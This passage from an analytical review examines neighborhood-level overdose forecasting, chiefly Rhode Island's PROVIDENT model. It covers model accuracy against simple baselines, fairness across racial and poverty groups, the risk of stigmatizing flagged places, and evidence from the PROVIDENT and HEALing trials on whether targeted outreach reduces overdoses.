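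Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) worked out the general problem in *Area-specific autoencoder spatiotemporal graph neural networks for opioid overdose death prediction*, a study of Ohio. If $n$ people live in an area and each has a probability $p$ of dying of an overdose in a given period, the expected number of deaths is $np$ and the typical chance variation is about $\sqrt{np}$. The ratio of signal to noise is then

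$$\frac{np}{\sqrt{np}} = \sqrt{np}.$$

For the average Rhode Island block group, $np$ is about 0.22 deaths per half-year, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.47, so the noise is about twice the signal. Chen and colleagues recommend forecasting for areas of at least 30,000 people. At the death rate they assume, 4 per 10,000 a year, an area that size would average about one overdose death a month.

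By that standard, a block group is roughly ten to fifty times too small. But Chen and colleagues want to know how many people will die in each area, while an outreach program mostly needs to know which areas to put first. Pooling the flagged block groups recovers much of the precision. A single flagged block group has an expected 0.49 deaths, give or take 0.70, while all 162 together have an expected 79, give or take about 9. A health department can therefore have some confidence in the list as a whole but very little in any single entry.

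### Simpler models and stronger baselines

PROVIDENT is hard to copy because its developers wrote it in two programming languages and, as they acknowledge, put predictive performance ahead of transparency. Halifax and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the PROVIDENT team, wanted a version that an ordinary health department could run. They began with 352 variables from six sources, screened out most of them, and then fitted either a linear regression or a random forest. They trained each model on three half-years and tested it on the next, then moved both periods forward six months and repeated the process.

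The models had the same kind of target as PROVIDENT, set at several scales. A model that flagged a given share of block groups was supposed to capture twice that share of deaths. Shorter lists suit expensive services, such as a van that starts people on buprenorphine, while naloxone distribution can cover more areas. Most models met the target on average when they flagged 5%, 10% or 15% of block groups. At 20% only four did, all linear regressions. One used all six data sources, and the other three used census data plus ambulance responses, prescriptions or prison releases.

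Forecasts from census data and the previous six months of deaths fell short at 20%. As the signal-to-noise ratio above would suggest, six months of deaths is too little data to reveal a block group's underlying risk. Ambulance crews see many more overdoses than medical examiners do. Ranking by a single variable, such as the number of ambulance responses, usually did only slightly worse than a full model.

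These results suggest that a county without a data science team could reasonably start with a regression on two datasets, but the evidence has limits. Halifax and colleagues compared the simple models with their own six-source model, not with PROVIDENT. In their first test period, the first half of 2021, the linear model with census and ambulance data missed the 40% target, while PROVIDENT captured 45.7% of deaths. Rhode Island's well-kept central records may also make any model perform better than it would in places with poorer records.

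In *Spatiotemporal forecasting of opioid-related fatal overdoses*, Heuton, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model beats a good average of past deaths. They forecast yearly opioid deaths by census tract, an area of about 4,000 people, in Massachusetts and in Cook County, Illinois. They assumed that officials could intervene in 100 tracts and compared seven published or standard methods with a four-year average, the length that had done best when they tested several on an earlier year.

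The percentage of best possible reach is similar to the capture rate. It divides the deaths in the 100 chosen tracts by the deaths in the 100 tracts that turned out to have the most, so 100% means no other choice of 100 tracts would have included more deaths. The capture rate instead divides by the deaths in all tracts.

| Method | Massachusetts, 2020–2021 | Cook County, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
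| 100 tracts chosen at random | 25.1% | 21.7% |
| CASTNet (neural network) | 54.4% | 75.2% |
| Gradient boosting | 59.5% | 77.1% |
| Four-year average of deaths | 59.8% | 80.1% |
| Best model (Bayesian spatiotemporal) | 62.0% | 80.2% |

The best model estimates each tract's risk partly from neighboring tracts and the tract's own history. In Massachusetts, the tracts it picked had about ten more deaths a year than those picked using the four-year average, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. In Cook County the difference was less than one death a year. CASTNet, a neural network that had done well against its competitors in Chicago and Cincinnati, did worse than the four-year average in both Massachusetts and Cook County, although here it used yearly tract data and census-based vulnerability scores instead of weekly crime counts.

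Heuton and colleagues also show why the choice of accuracy measure matters. In Massachusetts, a Gaussian process model was among the best by average error, yet the 100 tracts it picked had 18 fewer deaths a year than the 100 picked by the best model. Average error gives equal weight to every tract, including the many with almost no deaths.

These findings seem to conflict with PROVIDENT's eight-point lead over its baseline. Past deaths may be more informative in Massachusetts and Cook County, where the average tract had more than one opioid death a year. PROVIDENT may also have benefited from ambulance and prescription records, which Heuton and colleagues lacked. Or its baseline may have been too easy to beat, because it counted deaths over all the training years without checking whether a shorter period would predict better. These explanations have different implications for a health department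 deciding whether to pay for a model. Testing a tuned average on Rhode Island's own block groups would do much to distinguish them.

### How the flags move

In *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services*, Skinner, Goedel and colleagues (2025) tracked six sets of PROVIDENT forecasts between November 2021 and August 2024 to see whether the same neighborhoods were flagged each time. If they were, a department could use one list for years.

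They found that 73.4% of block groups were rarely or never flagged, 18.7% were flagged in several periods but not all, and 7.9%, or about 64 block groups, were flagged every time. These block groups filled some 40% of the 162 places on the list, and the block groups in the other 100 or so places changed to varying degrees. Of the 64 possible sequences of flagged and unflagged across the six forecasts, 60 occurred.

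The permanently flagged block groups are probably the easiest to identify, since a place with deaths year after year would appear on any list of past deaths. A few may be flagged because of the municipal rule, which can pick the same block group in a small town every time. Skinner and colleagues note that the more consistently flagged areas were poorer and had fewer white residents, which matters for judging whether the model is fair.

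Skinner and colleagues regard changes in which block groups are flagged as a reason to keep updating the forecasts, because new needs emerge. That is probably right for some block groups, but a flag can change when the underlying risk has barely changed. The model flags block groups ranked above a fixed cutoff, so one that ranks 150th in one period and 170th in the next loses its flag, even if its forecast has barely moved. One death or a few ambulance calls may be enough to cause that drop. A department could reduce needless reshuffling by keeping services in an area until it has dropped well below the cutoff, and by telling outreach workers how close each area is to the cutoff.

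There is independent evidence that hot spots spread. Barboza-Salerno and Harrington (2026), in *Spatial Patterns of Opioid Overdose Mortality Risk*, estimated the risk of opioid death in 2,347 Cook County block groups from 2018 to 2023. The number with more than twice the expected risk rose from 37 to 104, then fell to 99. Some of this increase may be a statistical artifact, because their model pulls estimates toward the average when deaths are few, so high-risk areas become easier to confirm as deaths rise. Even so, a list drawn up in 2018 would have missed many of the later hot spots.

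### Forecasts for counties and districts

Researchers in other states have responded to the shortage of events by forecasting for larger areas. In Kentucky, Mullen, Harris and colleagues (2024) used ambulance records of suspected opioid overdoses in *Implementation and Assessment of Machine Learning Models for Forecasting Suspected Opioid Overdoses*, and first counted how often an area had none.

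| Area | Number in Kentucky | Years with none | Quarters with none | Months with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development district | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| County | 120 | 3% | 8% | 23% |
| Census tract | 1,292 | 11% | 36% | 63% |
| Block group | 3,474 | 31% | 62% | 82% |

Because the smallest areas often had no recorded overdoses, Mullen and colleagues made forecasts for counties and for development districts, which are groups of neighboring counties that plan services together. They recommend district forecasts for sparsely populated counties and separate forecasts for larger ones.

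As in Rhode Island, a moderately simple model did best, with a one-layer neural network outperforming both a linear regression and a much larger transformer network. Adding a few common inputs, such as trends in nearby counties, reduced the average error from 0.174 to 0.160, on a scale where 1 is an area's worst month. Adding every available input raised it to 0.201. The monthly records began only in 2018, so there was too little history to separate useful inputs from coincidences.

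Kentucky publishes these forecasts on a public dashboard and updates them every month to cover the next three months. Mullen and colleagues consider forecasts more than a few months ahead unsuitable for planning a response, because the trend may have changed by then.

The Ohio study by Chen and colleagues shows how hard it is to predict such changes. Their model uses urine drug tests, social data and links between neighboring counties to forecast each county's deaths for a coming quarter. Its forecasts were off by an average of 0.86 deaths per county per quarter, compared with 1.97 for the most similar competing network. When predicting whether a county's deaths would rise, hold steady or fall, it was correct 38.3% of the time. Always predicting a fall would have been correct 36.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues plan to put the model on the Ohio health department's website, where its estimates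 of the number of deaths deserve more trust than its predictions of whether deaths will rise or fall.

### When the drug supply or the trend shifts

A forecast assumes that the patterns in its training data will continue. The simplest way this assumption can fail is for the overall number of deaths to change. Rhode Island's overdose deaths fell 25%, from 436 in 2022 to 329 in 2024, according to Ocean State Media's *Rhode Island Overdose Deaths Decline for Second Year in a Row*. A model trained on the earlier years would predict too many deaths for 2024. If deaths fell by the same percentage in every neighborhood, the ranking of neighborhoods and the expected capture rate would not change. A department could still use the forecast to choose where to send a van, but it would order too much naloxone if it based the order on the predicted number of deaths.

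Tree-based models forecast by averaging past outcomes, so they have trouble predicting deaths beyond their earlier range. Halifax and colleagues suspect that this is one reason their random forests did worse than linear regression while deaths in Rhode Island were rising. PROVIDENT's gradient boosting also relies on trees, but the problem affects it less because PROVIDENT uses the forecasts only to rank neighborhoods.

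A change in where people die harms forecasts more. If a stronger batch of fentanyl reaches one part of a state, or a new counterfeit pill attracts younger buyers in another, the old ranking becomes wrong. Five-year census averages won't reveal the change. Ambulance calls may show it within days, but a model that relearns its weights every six months will respond more slowly. Inputs can also become less predictive, as painkiller prescriptions did when illegal fentanyl took over.

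PROVIDENT has passed one test of this kind. Its training data ended before the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted drug markets and treatment, and its capture rate was higher in the three half-years that followed than in late 2019. But the validation ended in June 2021, before Rhode Island's two years of decline, and the model may not perform as well during a decline as it did during a rise.

In Kentucky, Mullen and colleagues compared a model trained once with the same model retrained every three months as new records arrived. Retraining cut the error of their best model by about 11% for counties and by about half for the state as a whole. Sudden shifts remain a problem even with retraining, because the model can learn only from overdoses that have already happened.

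A program that works will also distort the data used to test and retrain its forecasts. If outreach workers prevent deaths in flagged neighborhoods, a smaller share of the remaining deaths will occur there, and the capture rate will drop even though the model picked the right places. A model retrained on that data will underestimate the risk those neighborhoods would face without outreach, and may stop flagging them. PROVIDENT's developers recognized that a successful trial would affect their later data this way, though they thought this was unlikely to matter for their early results. The trial's comparison neighborhoods offer a partial check, because the forecasts did not direct any services there. A health department that used such a model everywhere would have no comparison group, and would find it hard to tell whether a falling capture rate meant that the forecasts were failing or that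 the program was working.

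## Which neighborhoods are flagged, and when that is unfair

Two lists of neighborhoods can have the same capture rate but lead to help for very different people, so PROVIDENT's developers also reported what kinds of neighborhood the model flagged. They sorted Rhode Island's urban block groups by race and its nonurban ones by poverty, defining high poverty as more than 20% of residents living below the federal poverty line.

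The table shows the average share of each kind of block group that the model and the practice-as-usual baseline flagged in the two validation periods. The block group counts in the second column are inferred from the published percentages.

| Kind of block group | Number | Flagged by PROVIDENT | Flagged by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, majority non-White | 102 | 52.5% | 42.7% |
| Urban, integrated | 162 | 29.0% | 20.1% |
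| Urban, majority White | 202 | 5.0% | 13.4% |
| Nonurban, high-poverty | 36 | 32.0% | 30.6% |
| Nonurban, low-poverty | 307 | 13.1% | 15.7% |

PROVIDENT flagged majority non-White urban block groups about ten times as often as majority White ones, while the baseline flagged them about three times as often. In each period, PROVIDENT flagged about 25 fewer majority White urban areas and low-poverty nonurban areas than the baseline did. Ten of those flags went instead to majority non-White neighborhoods, and most of the rest went to integrated ones. The same racial pattern appeared in all four test and validation periods.

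The poverty figures are less stable. Among the state's 36 high-poverty nonurban block groups, the model's lead over the baseline in validation amounts to half a block group. In the earlier test periods, the baseline flagged 43.1% of these areas and the model 27.8%, a difference of five or six block groups. With so few areas, it is hard to say whether the model helps or hurts them.

### Equal rates or equal need

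One standard of fairness requires a model to flag the same share of every kind of neighborhood. At the statewide rate of 20%, PROVIDENT would flag about 20 majority non-White urban block groups and 40 majority White ones. It flagged about 53 and 10, respectively. Equal rates are appealing because a person who uses fentanyl would have roughly the same chance of living in a flagged area whatever the neighborhood's racial makeup.

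A second standard requires flags in proportion to need, which forecasters usually measure by deaths. The two standards conflict whenever death rates differ. A hypothetical state has 200 block groups and enough outreach workers for 40 of them. Forecasters expect 0.4 overdose deaths over six months in each of 100 block groups and 0.2 in each of the other 100, or 60 deaths in all.

| Rule | Flags in the higher-risk half | Flags in the lower-risk half | Expected deaths in flagged areas |
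|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| In proportion to deaths | 27 | 13 | 13 |
| Highest risk first | 40 | 0 | 16 |

Flagging both halves at equal rates covers a quarter fewer deaths than ranking by risk, because each flag moved to even out the rates goes from a place with 0.4 expected deaths to one with 0.2. Ranking by risk covers the most deaths but leaves the lower-risk half with no flags, even though a third of the deaths occur there. PROVIDENT ranks by risk, so its flags can be split much more unevenly than the deaths are. In real neighborhoods, risk overlaps between groups, so the split is less extreme than 40 to 0.

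PROVIDENT's flags match need only if the average majority non-White urban block group has about ten times as many deaths as the average majority White one. That is hard to believe, since the baseline uses only past deaths and still flagged 27 majority White urban block groups. PROVIDENT probably flags fewer majority White urban neighborhoods than their share of deaths would justify. The published tables can't confirm this, because they give the share of each group's neighborhoods that the model flagged, not the share of each group's deaths that it captured. Okunola and colleagues found the same gap in reports on most overdose models. PROVIDENT's flags did capture more deaths overall than the baseline's, so the shift toward non-White and integrated neighborhoods did not reduce overall accuracy.

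Deaths are also an incomplete measure of need. In *Stemming the Tide of the US Overdose Crisis*, Cerdá, Neill and colleagues (2025) report that overdose deaths fell by 7% among White Americans from 2022 to 2023 but rose by 3% among Black Americans, who are also less likely to receive naloxone and addiction treatment. One more outreach visit may therefore achieve more in one neighborhood than in another with the same number of deaths. If need means unmet need, there is a case for flagging more of the places with few services. However, these national figures compare people by race rather than neighborhoods, and some people who die in majority non-White neighborhoods are White.

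New data sources could make need harder to see in some places. Okunola and colleagues point out that wastewater testing misses rural homes without sewers, and that models using social media underrepresent older people and people who post in languages other than English. A model that relied on such data could fail to flag these communities only because it had little data on them.

PROVIDENT's tables also don't break results down by race and poverty together, so a reader can't tell how the model treats poor, majority White urban areas. Cerdá and colleagues recommend checking combinations of traits, because barriers to care can compound. Testing every combination could take years, but they describe algorithms that find the worst-affected subgroup in seconds and correct for the false alarms such a search produces. But in a state with 809 block groups, many subgroups would be even smaller than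 the 36 high-poverty nonurban areas.

### The same flag as a benefit and as a burden

Both standards assume that a neighborhood is better off with a flag. Whether it is depends on the response. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the shares of two kinds of neighborhood that a model flags, and let $v$ be the average effect of the response on residents, positive if it helps them and negative if it harms them. The gap between what the two kinds of neighborhood receive is

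$$(f_A - f_B)\,v.$$

For majority non-White and majority White urban areas in Rhode Island, $f_A - f_B$ is $0.525 - 0.050 = 0.475$. If the response is naloxone and rides to a clinic, $v$ is positive and majority non-White neighborhoods gain the most. If the response is stops and arrests that leave residents worse off, $v$ is negative and the same neighborhoods lose the most. Drug arrests in the United States already fall unequally by race. The model and its accuracy are the same in both cases, so judging whether the flags are fair requires knowing who will act on them and how.

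The response also determines which errors matter, so a model can pass the fairness check for one response and fail it for another. A needless outreach visit wastes an afternoon at worst, so a health department should worry mainly about deaths in places it did not flag, and should check whether it misses a larger share of them in some communities than in others. When predictions direct patrols, the main concern is flags that lead police to stop people who have done nothing, and the check should compare how often this happens in each group.

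Okunola and colleagues want hot spot labels to bring services rather than punishment. They ask health departments to audit each map before using it. The audit would compare overdose rates and access to naloxone and medication inside and outside the flagged areas, broken down by race, ethnicity and rural or urban location. They would count a forecast that misses rising deaths in a marginalized community as a failure of the model.

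PROVIDENT's team decided in advance how its forecasts would be used. In *Sometimes I'm interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers*, a study of the outreach groups that used the forecasts, Gray, Krieger and colleagues (2025) report that every user signed an agreement not to share them with law enforcement. Cerdá and colleagues recommend judging a forecast by how many neighborhoods services can reach, how many deaths the program aims to prevent, how the flags are distributed across social groups, and how local partners want to spread resources. Those are sensible criteria for a health program, but a police department could address all four and still do harm, because the criteria don't cover who responds to the forecast.

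Because $v$ is an average, the formula does not show some disagreements. A shopkeeper who has asked for patrols and a neighbor who carries heroin will feel very differently about the same police car. Calling a response "health" does not settle its value either. *Post-overdose interventions triggered by calling 911* describes programs that follow up an overdose with a home visit by clinicians, police or a mixed team, depending on the place. A person might welcome a nurse but refuse to open the door to an officer, so a department has to specify who will visit.

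### Can a health map stigmatize a neighborhood?

A flag could do harm even if police never see it, because landlords, employers and home buyers might avoid a street that a public map marks as an overdose hot spot. Direct evidence on whether overdose maps have this effect is scarce, and the nearest comparison comes from COVID-19. *Spatial Syndromic Surveillance and COVID-19 in the U.S.* mapped local clusters of infection and limited its naming of towns and neighborhoods to avoid stigmatizing them. The paper also argued that an effective response eventually needs detailed local information, and raised the possibility that the stigma around care homes with outbreaks had faded as outbreaks became common. Its caution is reasonable, but it did not measure any harm from the maps.

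There is better evidence of hostility toward the services that a flag may bring. *Implementation of mobile medical units for naloxone distribution and MOUD linkage* reports that some mobile units in Ohio lost sites they had been using because of negative views of their work. *Client experiences using a new supervised consumption service in Sudbury, Ontario* reports that nine clients (45% of those interviewed) said many residents and business owners did not support the site, where people use drugs with staff on hand. Clients traced much of the stigma to years of visible drug use and discarded needles downtown. A map may add little to the reputation of a neighborhood already known for drug use. The greater risk may be for places that few people associate with drugs until they appear on the map.

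Rhode Island's researchers have tried to limit the danger by matching each map to its audience. *Public Health Dashboards in Overdose Prevention* (Yedinak, Krieger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website with simple maps, an earlier project that gave census tracts "vulnerability scores," and PROVIDENT, which maps the smallest areas and requires a password. The researchers worked with community groups on the wording and advise showing a place's history, including redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in neighborhoods that lenders marked as risky, often because Black people lived there. They want readers to blame disinvestment rather than residents. This may work, but they do not test whether it changes what readers think.

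Gray and colleagues also describe a public version of the PROVIDENT dashboard that needs no login. Members of the public have not signed the confidentiality agreement, so any protection has to come from limiting what the map shows.

People disagree about how precisely to record overdose locations. For *Ethical by Design* (2022), Claborn, Creech and colleagues interviewed 74 people in Texas, 24 of whom used drugs, while designing an overdose reporting tool. Harm reduction workers wanted precise locations to plan their outreach, but such locations also expose more of the people on the street. People who used drugs suggested recording only the general part of town, and cared more about where the drugs had been bought.

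### Neighborhoods without a flag

During validation, about 56% of Rhode Island's overdose deaths occurred in unflagged neighborhoods, so a health department that moved every service into flagged areas would leave the neighborhoods with most of the deaths unserved. The higher death rate in flagged areas is a good reason to send the next van there first, but not to withdraw naloxone from other neighborhoods.

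Extra hours in one neighborhood often mean fewer in another. Marshall, Yedinak and colleagues (2023) observe in *Transforming data for harm reduction progress* that harm reduction groups already have to serve a growing and more widely scattered population. Outreach staff told Gray and colleagues that they were short of people and covering several jobs. One also said that the health department's existing hot spot maps did not really dictate where the team went. If most teams treat forecasts the same way, the forecasts will do little to help flagged neighborhoods or harm unflagged ones.

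Someone still has to decide how much service an unflagged area keeps. *Ethical challenges and opportunities for integrating predictive analytics in community-based overdose prevention* (Allen, Urmanche and colleagues, 2026) lists such equity trade-offs among five ethical problems with these forecasts. Another is that a model can displace community members from the decision. Residents and outreach workers may know that an unflagged block has just lost its only clinic, but a forecast might not reflect the loss for months.

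Rhode Island also had to choose between fairness to neighborhoods and fairness to towns. Suppose that, in the hypothetical state above, the 100 higher-risk block groups are all in one city and the other 100 are spread evenly over five towns. Ranking statewide puts all 40 flags in the city and covers 16 expected deaths. Flagging the top 20% within each municipality equalizes flagging rates across municipalities but covers only 12. Guaranteeing each town one flag and ranking the rest statewide covers 15. PROVIDENT uses a rule close to this compromise.

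The rule can determine at most 39 of PROVIDENT's 162 flags, and probably determines far fewer, because many municipalities would have a flagged neighborhood even without it. The health department wanted the rule in order to be fair to towns, but it may be less fair by race. Rhode Island's urban neighborhoods are more racially diverse than its nonurban ones, so reserving a flag for a small town probably takes one from a more diverse city neighborhood.

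Who pays for the services also affects which ranking makes sense. Drug companies are paying state and local governments more than $50 billion over 18 years to settle opioid lawsuits, and 85% of it must go to treatment and prevention, according to Cerdá and colleagues. A town spending its own share needs to know which of its neighborhoods are most at risk, even if none of them would make a statewide list. A state health department dividing its share among towns has a stronger case for a single statewide ranking.

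## Whether sending health services to predicted hot spots prevents overdoses

Any method of dividing services among neighborhoods depends on those services preventing overdoses once they arrive. Forecasting also depends on outreach organizations reading the forecast and changing where they work in response.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the benefit shrinks if either assumption only partly holds. Let $c$ be the capture rate, $s$ the share of flagged neighborhoods where teams actually add services, and $e$ the share of deaths that the added services prevent there. If every flagged neighborhood has the same risk, the state's deaths fall by the fraction

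$$c \times s \times e.$$

PROVIDENT captured 44% of deaths in validation. If teams added services in half of the flagged neighborhoods and prevented a fifth of the deaths there, deaths statewide would fall by 4.4%. The same effort guided by the practice-as-usual baseline, which captured 36%, would lower them by 3.6%. The model's contribution would be the difference of 0.8 percentage points, or two or three lives a year in a state with 329 overdose deaths in 2024. The half and the fifth are guesses, but with any plausible values the gain from better targeting is much smaller than the gain from the services themselves. Saving two or three lives a year may well justify the cost of a map, but a difference that small would be hard to detect in a trial.

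### The PROVIDENT trial

PROVIDENT's researchers randomly assigned Rhode Island's 39 cities and towns to two groups. The trial ran from November 15, 2021 to August 15, 2024, according to a copy of its registry record on Syfrah (2021). In the intervention towns, outreach organizations could see which neighborhoods the model had flagged. In the control towns, the health department kept supplying its usual data and services, but the researchers hid the flags. The trial therefore mainly changed what organizations knew, not how much naloxone or how many staff they had.

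The main outcome is the number of fatal and nonfatal overdoses per 10,000 residents over the whole trial. Fatal overdoses are drug deaths that the medical examiner ruled accidental. Nonfatal overdoses are ambulance runs for suspected opioid overdoses that the patient survived.

A combined count of fatal and nonfatal overdoses can miss much of the benefit of a program that relies heavily on naloxone, which prevents deaths but not overdoses. Suppose 100 people overdose in a town, ambulances attend all of them, and ten die. If extra naloxone saves five of the ten, the town still has 100 overdoses. The count falls when services prevent overdoses, for example by helping someone start buprenorphine. It also falls if fewer overdoses lead to a 911 call, even if just as many people overdose. Counting only deaths would avoid these problems, but a small state has few deaths to compare.

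The researchers also switched from emergency department visits to ambulance records for counting nonfatal overdoses. The trial's protocol, *Preventing Overdose using Information and Data from the Environment (PROVIDENT)*, used emergency department visits. So did the registry record in February 2023, more than a year into the trial, according to Trials.co's copy, *Preventing Overdose Using Information and Data From the Environment (PROVIDENT)*. The reason may be harmless, since ambulance records better show where an overdose happened. But changing an outcome during a trial is a concern because researchers who have seen the data could pick the measure that suits them. The PROVIDENT team reduced that risk by not letting its modelers and outcome assessors know which towns were in which group.

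The trial's results appeared on the federal registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, under number NCT05096429 on April 9, 2026. Two weeks later Brandon Marshall, the Brown University epidemiologist who leads the project, discussed the findings in a webinar for NDARC, an Australian drug research center, which announced it in *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026). The published studies of the trial's dashboard cover how organizations used the forecasts. They do not report the trial's main result, the comparison of overdose rates between the two groups.

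### How much outreach groups used the dashboard

The researchers invited every organization that hands out harm reduction supplies across Rhode Island. Four joined, and one soon left because it had to move staff to other services. The remaining three provide most of the state's harm reduction services. Gray and colleagues report that the researchers paid each organization up to $10,000 a year for its staff to attend training on rates, charts and maps, and gave staff iPads for fieldwork. In return, they asked each organization to log in at least once and complete one neighborhood assessment every six months.

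During the trial, 36 people used the dashboard. They opened the pages for 630 of the 809 block groups but filled in surveys about only 84.

Skinner and colleagues tested whether the flags drew users' attention. The model also scored the control towns, where the dashboard hid the flags, so they could compare block groups whose flags users could see with equally risky ones whose flags were hidden. The table shows the share of block groups that anyone clicked on in each forecast period. The last column adjusts for earlier flags and clicks, ambulance calls, race, poverty, unemployment and rent burden. The figures for unflagged block groups come from adding up the published counts.

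| Forecast period | Flag shown | Flag hidden | Not flagged (intervention towns) | Adjusted ratio, shown to hidden (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021–Jun 2022 | 91.6% | 52.2% | 39.9% | 1.67 (1.31–2.14) |
| Jun–Nov 2022 | 28.7% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 2.20 (1.00–4.86) |
| Nov 2022–Jul 2023 | 61.1% | 43.3% | 21.8% | 1.29 (0.93–1.78) |
| Jul–Dec 2023 | 54.2% | 22.7% | 9.9% | 2.41 (1.50–3.86) |
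| Dec 2023–Jul 2024 | 31.5% | 32.9% | 32.4% | 0.97 (0.67–1.42) |

In the first four periods, users were more likely to open a block group when they could see its flag. The evidence is strongest for the first and fourth periods, but even there the intervals may be too narrow, because the analysis seems to treat block groups as independent although the researchers randomized whole towns. In the last period in the table, users opened about a third of the block groups whether or not the model had flagged them. Skinner and colleagues left out a sixth period, the trial's final five weeks, when the organizations hardly used the dashboard.

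Skinner and colleagues suggest that the effect disappeared partly because users kept returning to neighborhoods that were no longer flagged, but the counts give this explanation little support. In the last period, only 21 of the 132 unflagged block groups that users opened in the intervention towns had ever been flagged. Staff turnover or waning interest after the early training could explain the change just as well.

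In the control towns, outreach workers opened 52% of the block groups with hidden flags in the first period, but only 33% of the unflagged ones. Nothing on the screen distinguished the two, so the workers were probably drawn to places they already suspected were dangerous. Even an accurate forecast can't redirect workers if it agrees with their own judgment.

### Whether services moved

In *An overdose forecasting dashboard for local harm-reduction response*, Krieger, Yedinak and colleagues (2025) set out to measure whether the organizations used the predictions to allocate services. They measured logins, completed surveys and attendance at training, none of which shows where teams worked. An organization could do all three without moving any services, which is harder because sending a van to one place means taking it away from another.

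The best clues come from three focus groups that Gray and colleagues held with 15 outreach workers, case managers and coordinators between April and June 2022, about six months after the launch. In all three, participants most trusted what people on the street told them. One experienced worker thought the maps would probably help other people more, and some participants saw them as a tool for newer staff. The workers also described grief when clients died and long hours collecting data for funders, so the dashboard was one more task for them.

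Some workers did find uses for the tool. One looked up the five places with the most foot traffic in unfamiliar neighborhoods and started outreach there. Someone in the same focus group said that an area with an unexpected rise in overdoses had already been on the forecast map, and took this as a sign that the tool worked. This is weak evidence, because the model flags a fifth of all block groups, so some matches will occur by chance.

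These comments suggest that a forecast is most useful where nobody has experience to rely on, such as when an organization plans a new mobile route or hires new people. But the focus groups took place early in the trial, and the staff who volunteered may not represent their colleagues. Skinner and colleagues similarly suggest using the six-month forecasts to place new services, and the state's alerts for sudden spikes to organize a crisis response.

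The three organizations also worked in both groups of towns, which makes any difference in overdoses hard to interpret. If a team moved a weekly shift from a control town to a flagged neighborhood in an intervention town, three fewer people might overdose in that neighborhood and three more in the control town. The difference between the two groups would be six, even though the statewide total had not changed.

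The overlap could also hide a real benefit. Workers trained to read overdose data could use that training in control towns. Control towns also still received the state's spike alerts and its monthly hot spot maps, which highlight the five cities or towns with the most nonfatal overdoses. People who use drugs cross town lines, so naloxone handed out in one town may save someone in another.

Chance also mattered a great deal because the towns vary so much in size. The intervention towns contained 499 of the 809 block groups, and the control towns contained the other 310. Providence has about a sixth of the state's residents, so the results for whichever group included it would depend heavily on that one city.

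### The HEALing Communities Study

A much larger American trial, the HEALing Communities Study, tested whether expanding services across whole communities lowers deaths. The National Institutes of Health launched it in 2019 in 67 communities in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio. Researchers randomly chose 34 communities to start in January 2020 and had the other 33 wait until July 2022. The two groups began with similar opioid death rates, 39.9 and 41.0 per 100,000 adults, according to *Reach of Community-Selected Strategies to Reduce Opioid-Related Overdose Deaths*.

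In each community, a local coalition chose from a menu of proven practices, such as handing out naloxone and expanding treatment with buprenorphine or methadone. The study also ran publicity campaigns to reduce stigma. *Understanding Data Use in Community Coalitions* describes how the study hired field staff in Ohio, often local residents, to help coalitions carry out the practices and coordinate their data. Unlike PROVIDENT, HEALing did not forecast which neighborhoods would have the next deaths. It therefore provides evidence on $e$, the effect of services, but not on the value of targeting them with a model.

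In the main comparison, from July 2021 to June 2022, opioid overdoses killed 47.2 people per 100,000 in the intervention communities and 51.7 in the control communities. These figures come from NIDA's *NIH-funded intervention did not impact opioid-related overdose death rates over evaluation period* (2024), a summary from the federal institute that runs the study. The rate was 9% lower in the intervention group, but a difference that size could easily arise by chance.

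The comparison also began before most of the services were running. The coalitions eventually introduced 615 strategies, of which 254 concerned naloxone, 256 medication for opioid use disorder and 105 safer prescribing, but only 235 were in place by July 2021. COVID-19 had shut down much of public life two months after the launch, and after choosing their strategies, coalitions had only ten months to hire staff and build partnerships. Fentanyl was also spreading through the drug supply, often mixed with cocaine or methamphetamine. Because HEALing tested a program that was only partly in place, under very difficult conditions, it is a poor basis for concluding that the services don't work.

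Deaths from all drugs followed the same pattern. *Communities That HEAL Intervention and Mortality Including Polysubstance Overdose Deaths* reports 56.0 deaths per 100,000 people with the intervention and 61.1 without it. The best estimate is 8% fewer deaths, with a 95% interval from 22% fewer to 7% more. Results for single states are even less certain. The estimate is 18% fewer deaths for Ohio and 8% more for Kentucky, but Kentucky's interval runs from 34% fewer to 76% more.

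The difference was larger for nonfatal opioid overdoses. *The effectiveness of the Communities That HEAL intervention* used hospital records of emergency visits and admissions and found about 15% fewer in the intervention communities. Fewer people may have overdosed, or more may have survived with a friend's naloxone and never gone to a hospital.

HEALing also gives a rough idea of what PROVIDENT's trial could detect. The width of a trial's interval depends largely on how many communities it randomizes and how much they differ. If Rhode Island's towns varied as much as HEALing's communities, an interval based on 39 of them would be wider by a factor of about

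$$\sqrt{67/39} \approx 1.3$$

on the logarithmic scale that such analyses use. Overdoses would then have to fall by about a quarter for the trial to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Rhode Island counted nonfatal overdoses as well as deaths, and did so for almost three years, which removes some of the chance variation. Adjusting for each town's earlier overdose rate would remove more. But a drop of a quarter is about six times the 4.4% in the calculation above, and that figure was for the whole effect of the services and not only the model's share.

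If PROVIDENT's posted results show no significant difference, readers could therefore conclude little about whether forecasts help. A very large difference would be a reason to check whether the control towns had lost services.

### How much naloxone and outreach can do

The most optimistic case for sending services where the need is greatest comes from a simulation by Zang, Bessey and colleagues (2022), *Comparing Projected Fatal Overdose Outcomes and Costs of Strategies*. They modeled handing out 10,000 extra naloxone kits a year in Rhode Island and compared several ways of distributing them. The best strategy, giving the kits to people who inject drugs in proportion to each area's need, would prevent an estimated 25.3% of opioid overdose deaths.

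This is a projection that depends on assumptions about how often someone is there to use the kit. The simulation also combines choosing where to send kits with choosing who gets them. A van in the right neighborhood would achieve much less if it gave its kits to people who never meet anyone using opioids. The forecast can help choose the neighborhood, but reaching the right people depends on the relationships that Rhode Island's outreach workers value more than their maps.

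Brown University's *Fewer overdoses, not increased naloxone use, may help explain decline* (2026) reports that naloxone use did not rise relative to the number of overdoses as national overdose deaths fell after 2023. If so, deaths probably fell largely because fewer people overdosed. This is consistent with naloxone saving people who receive it, but it suggests that the national decline is not evidence for any particular plan to distribute more.

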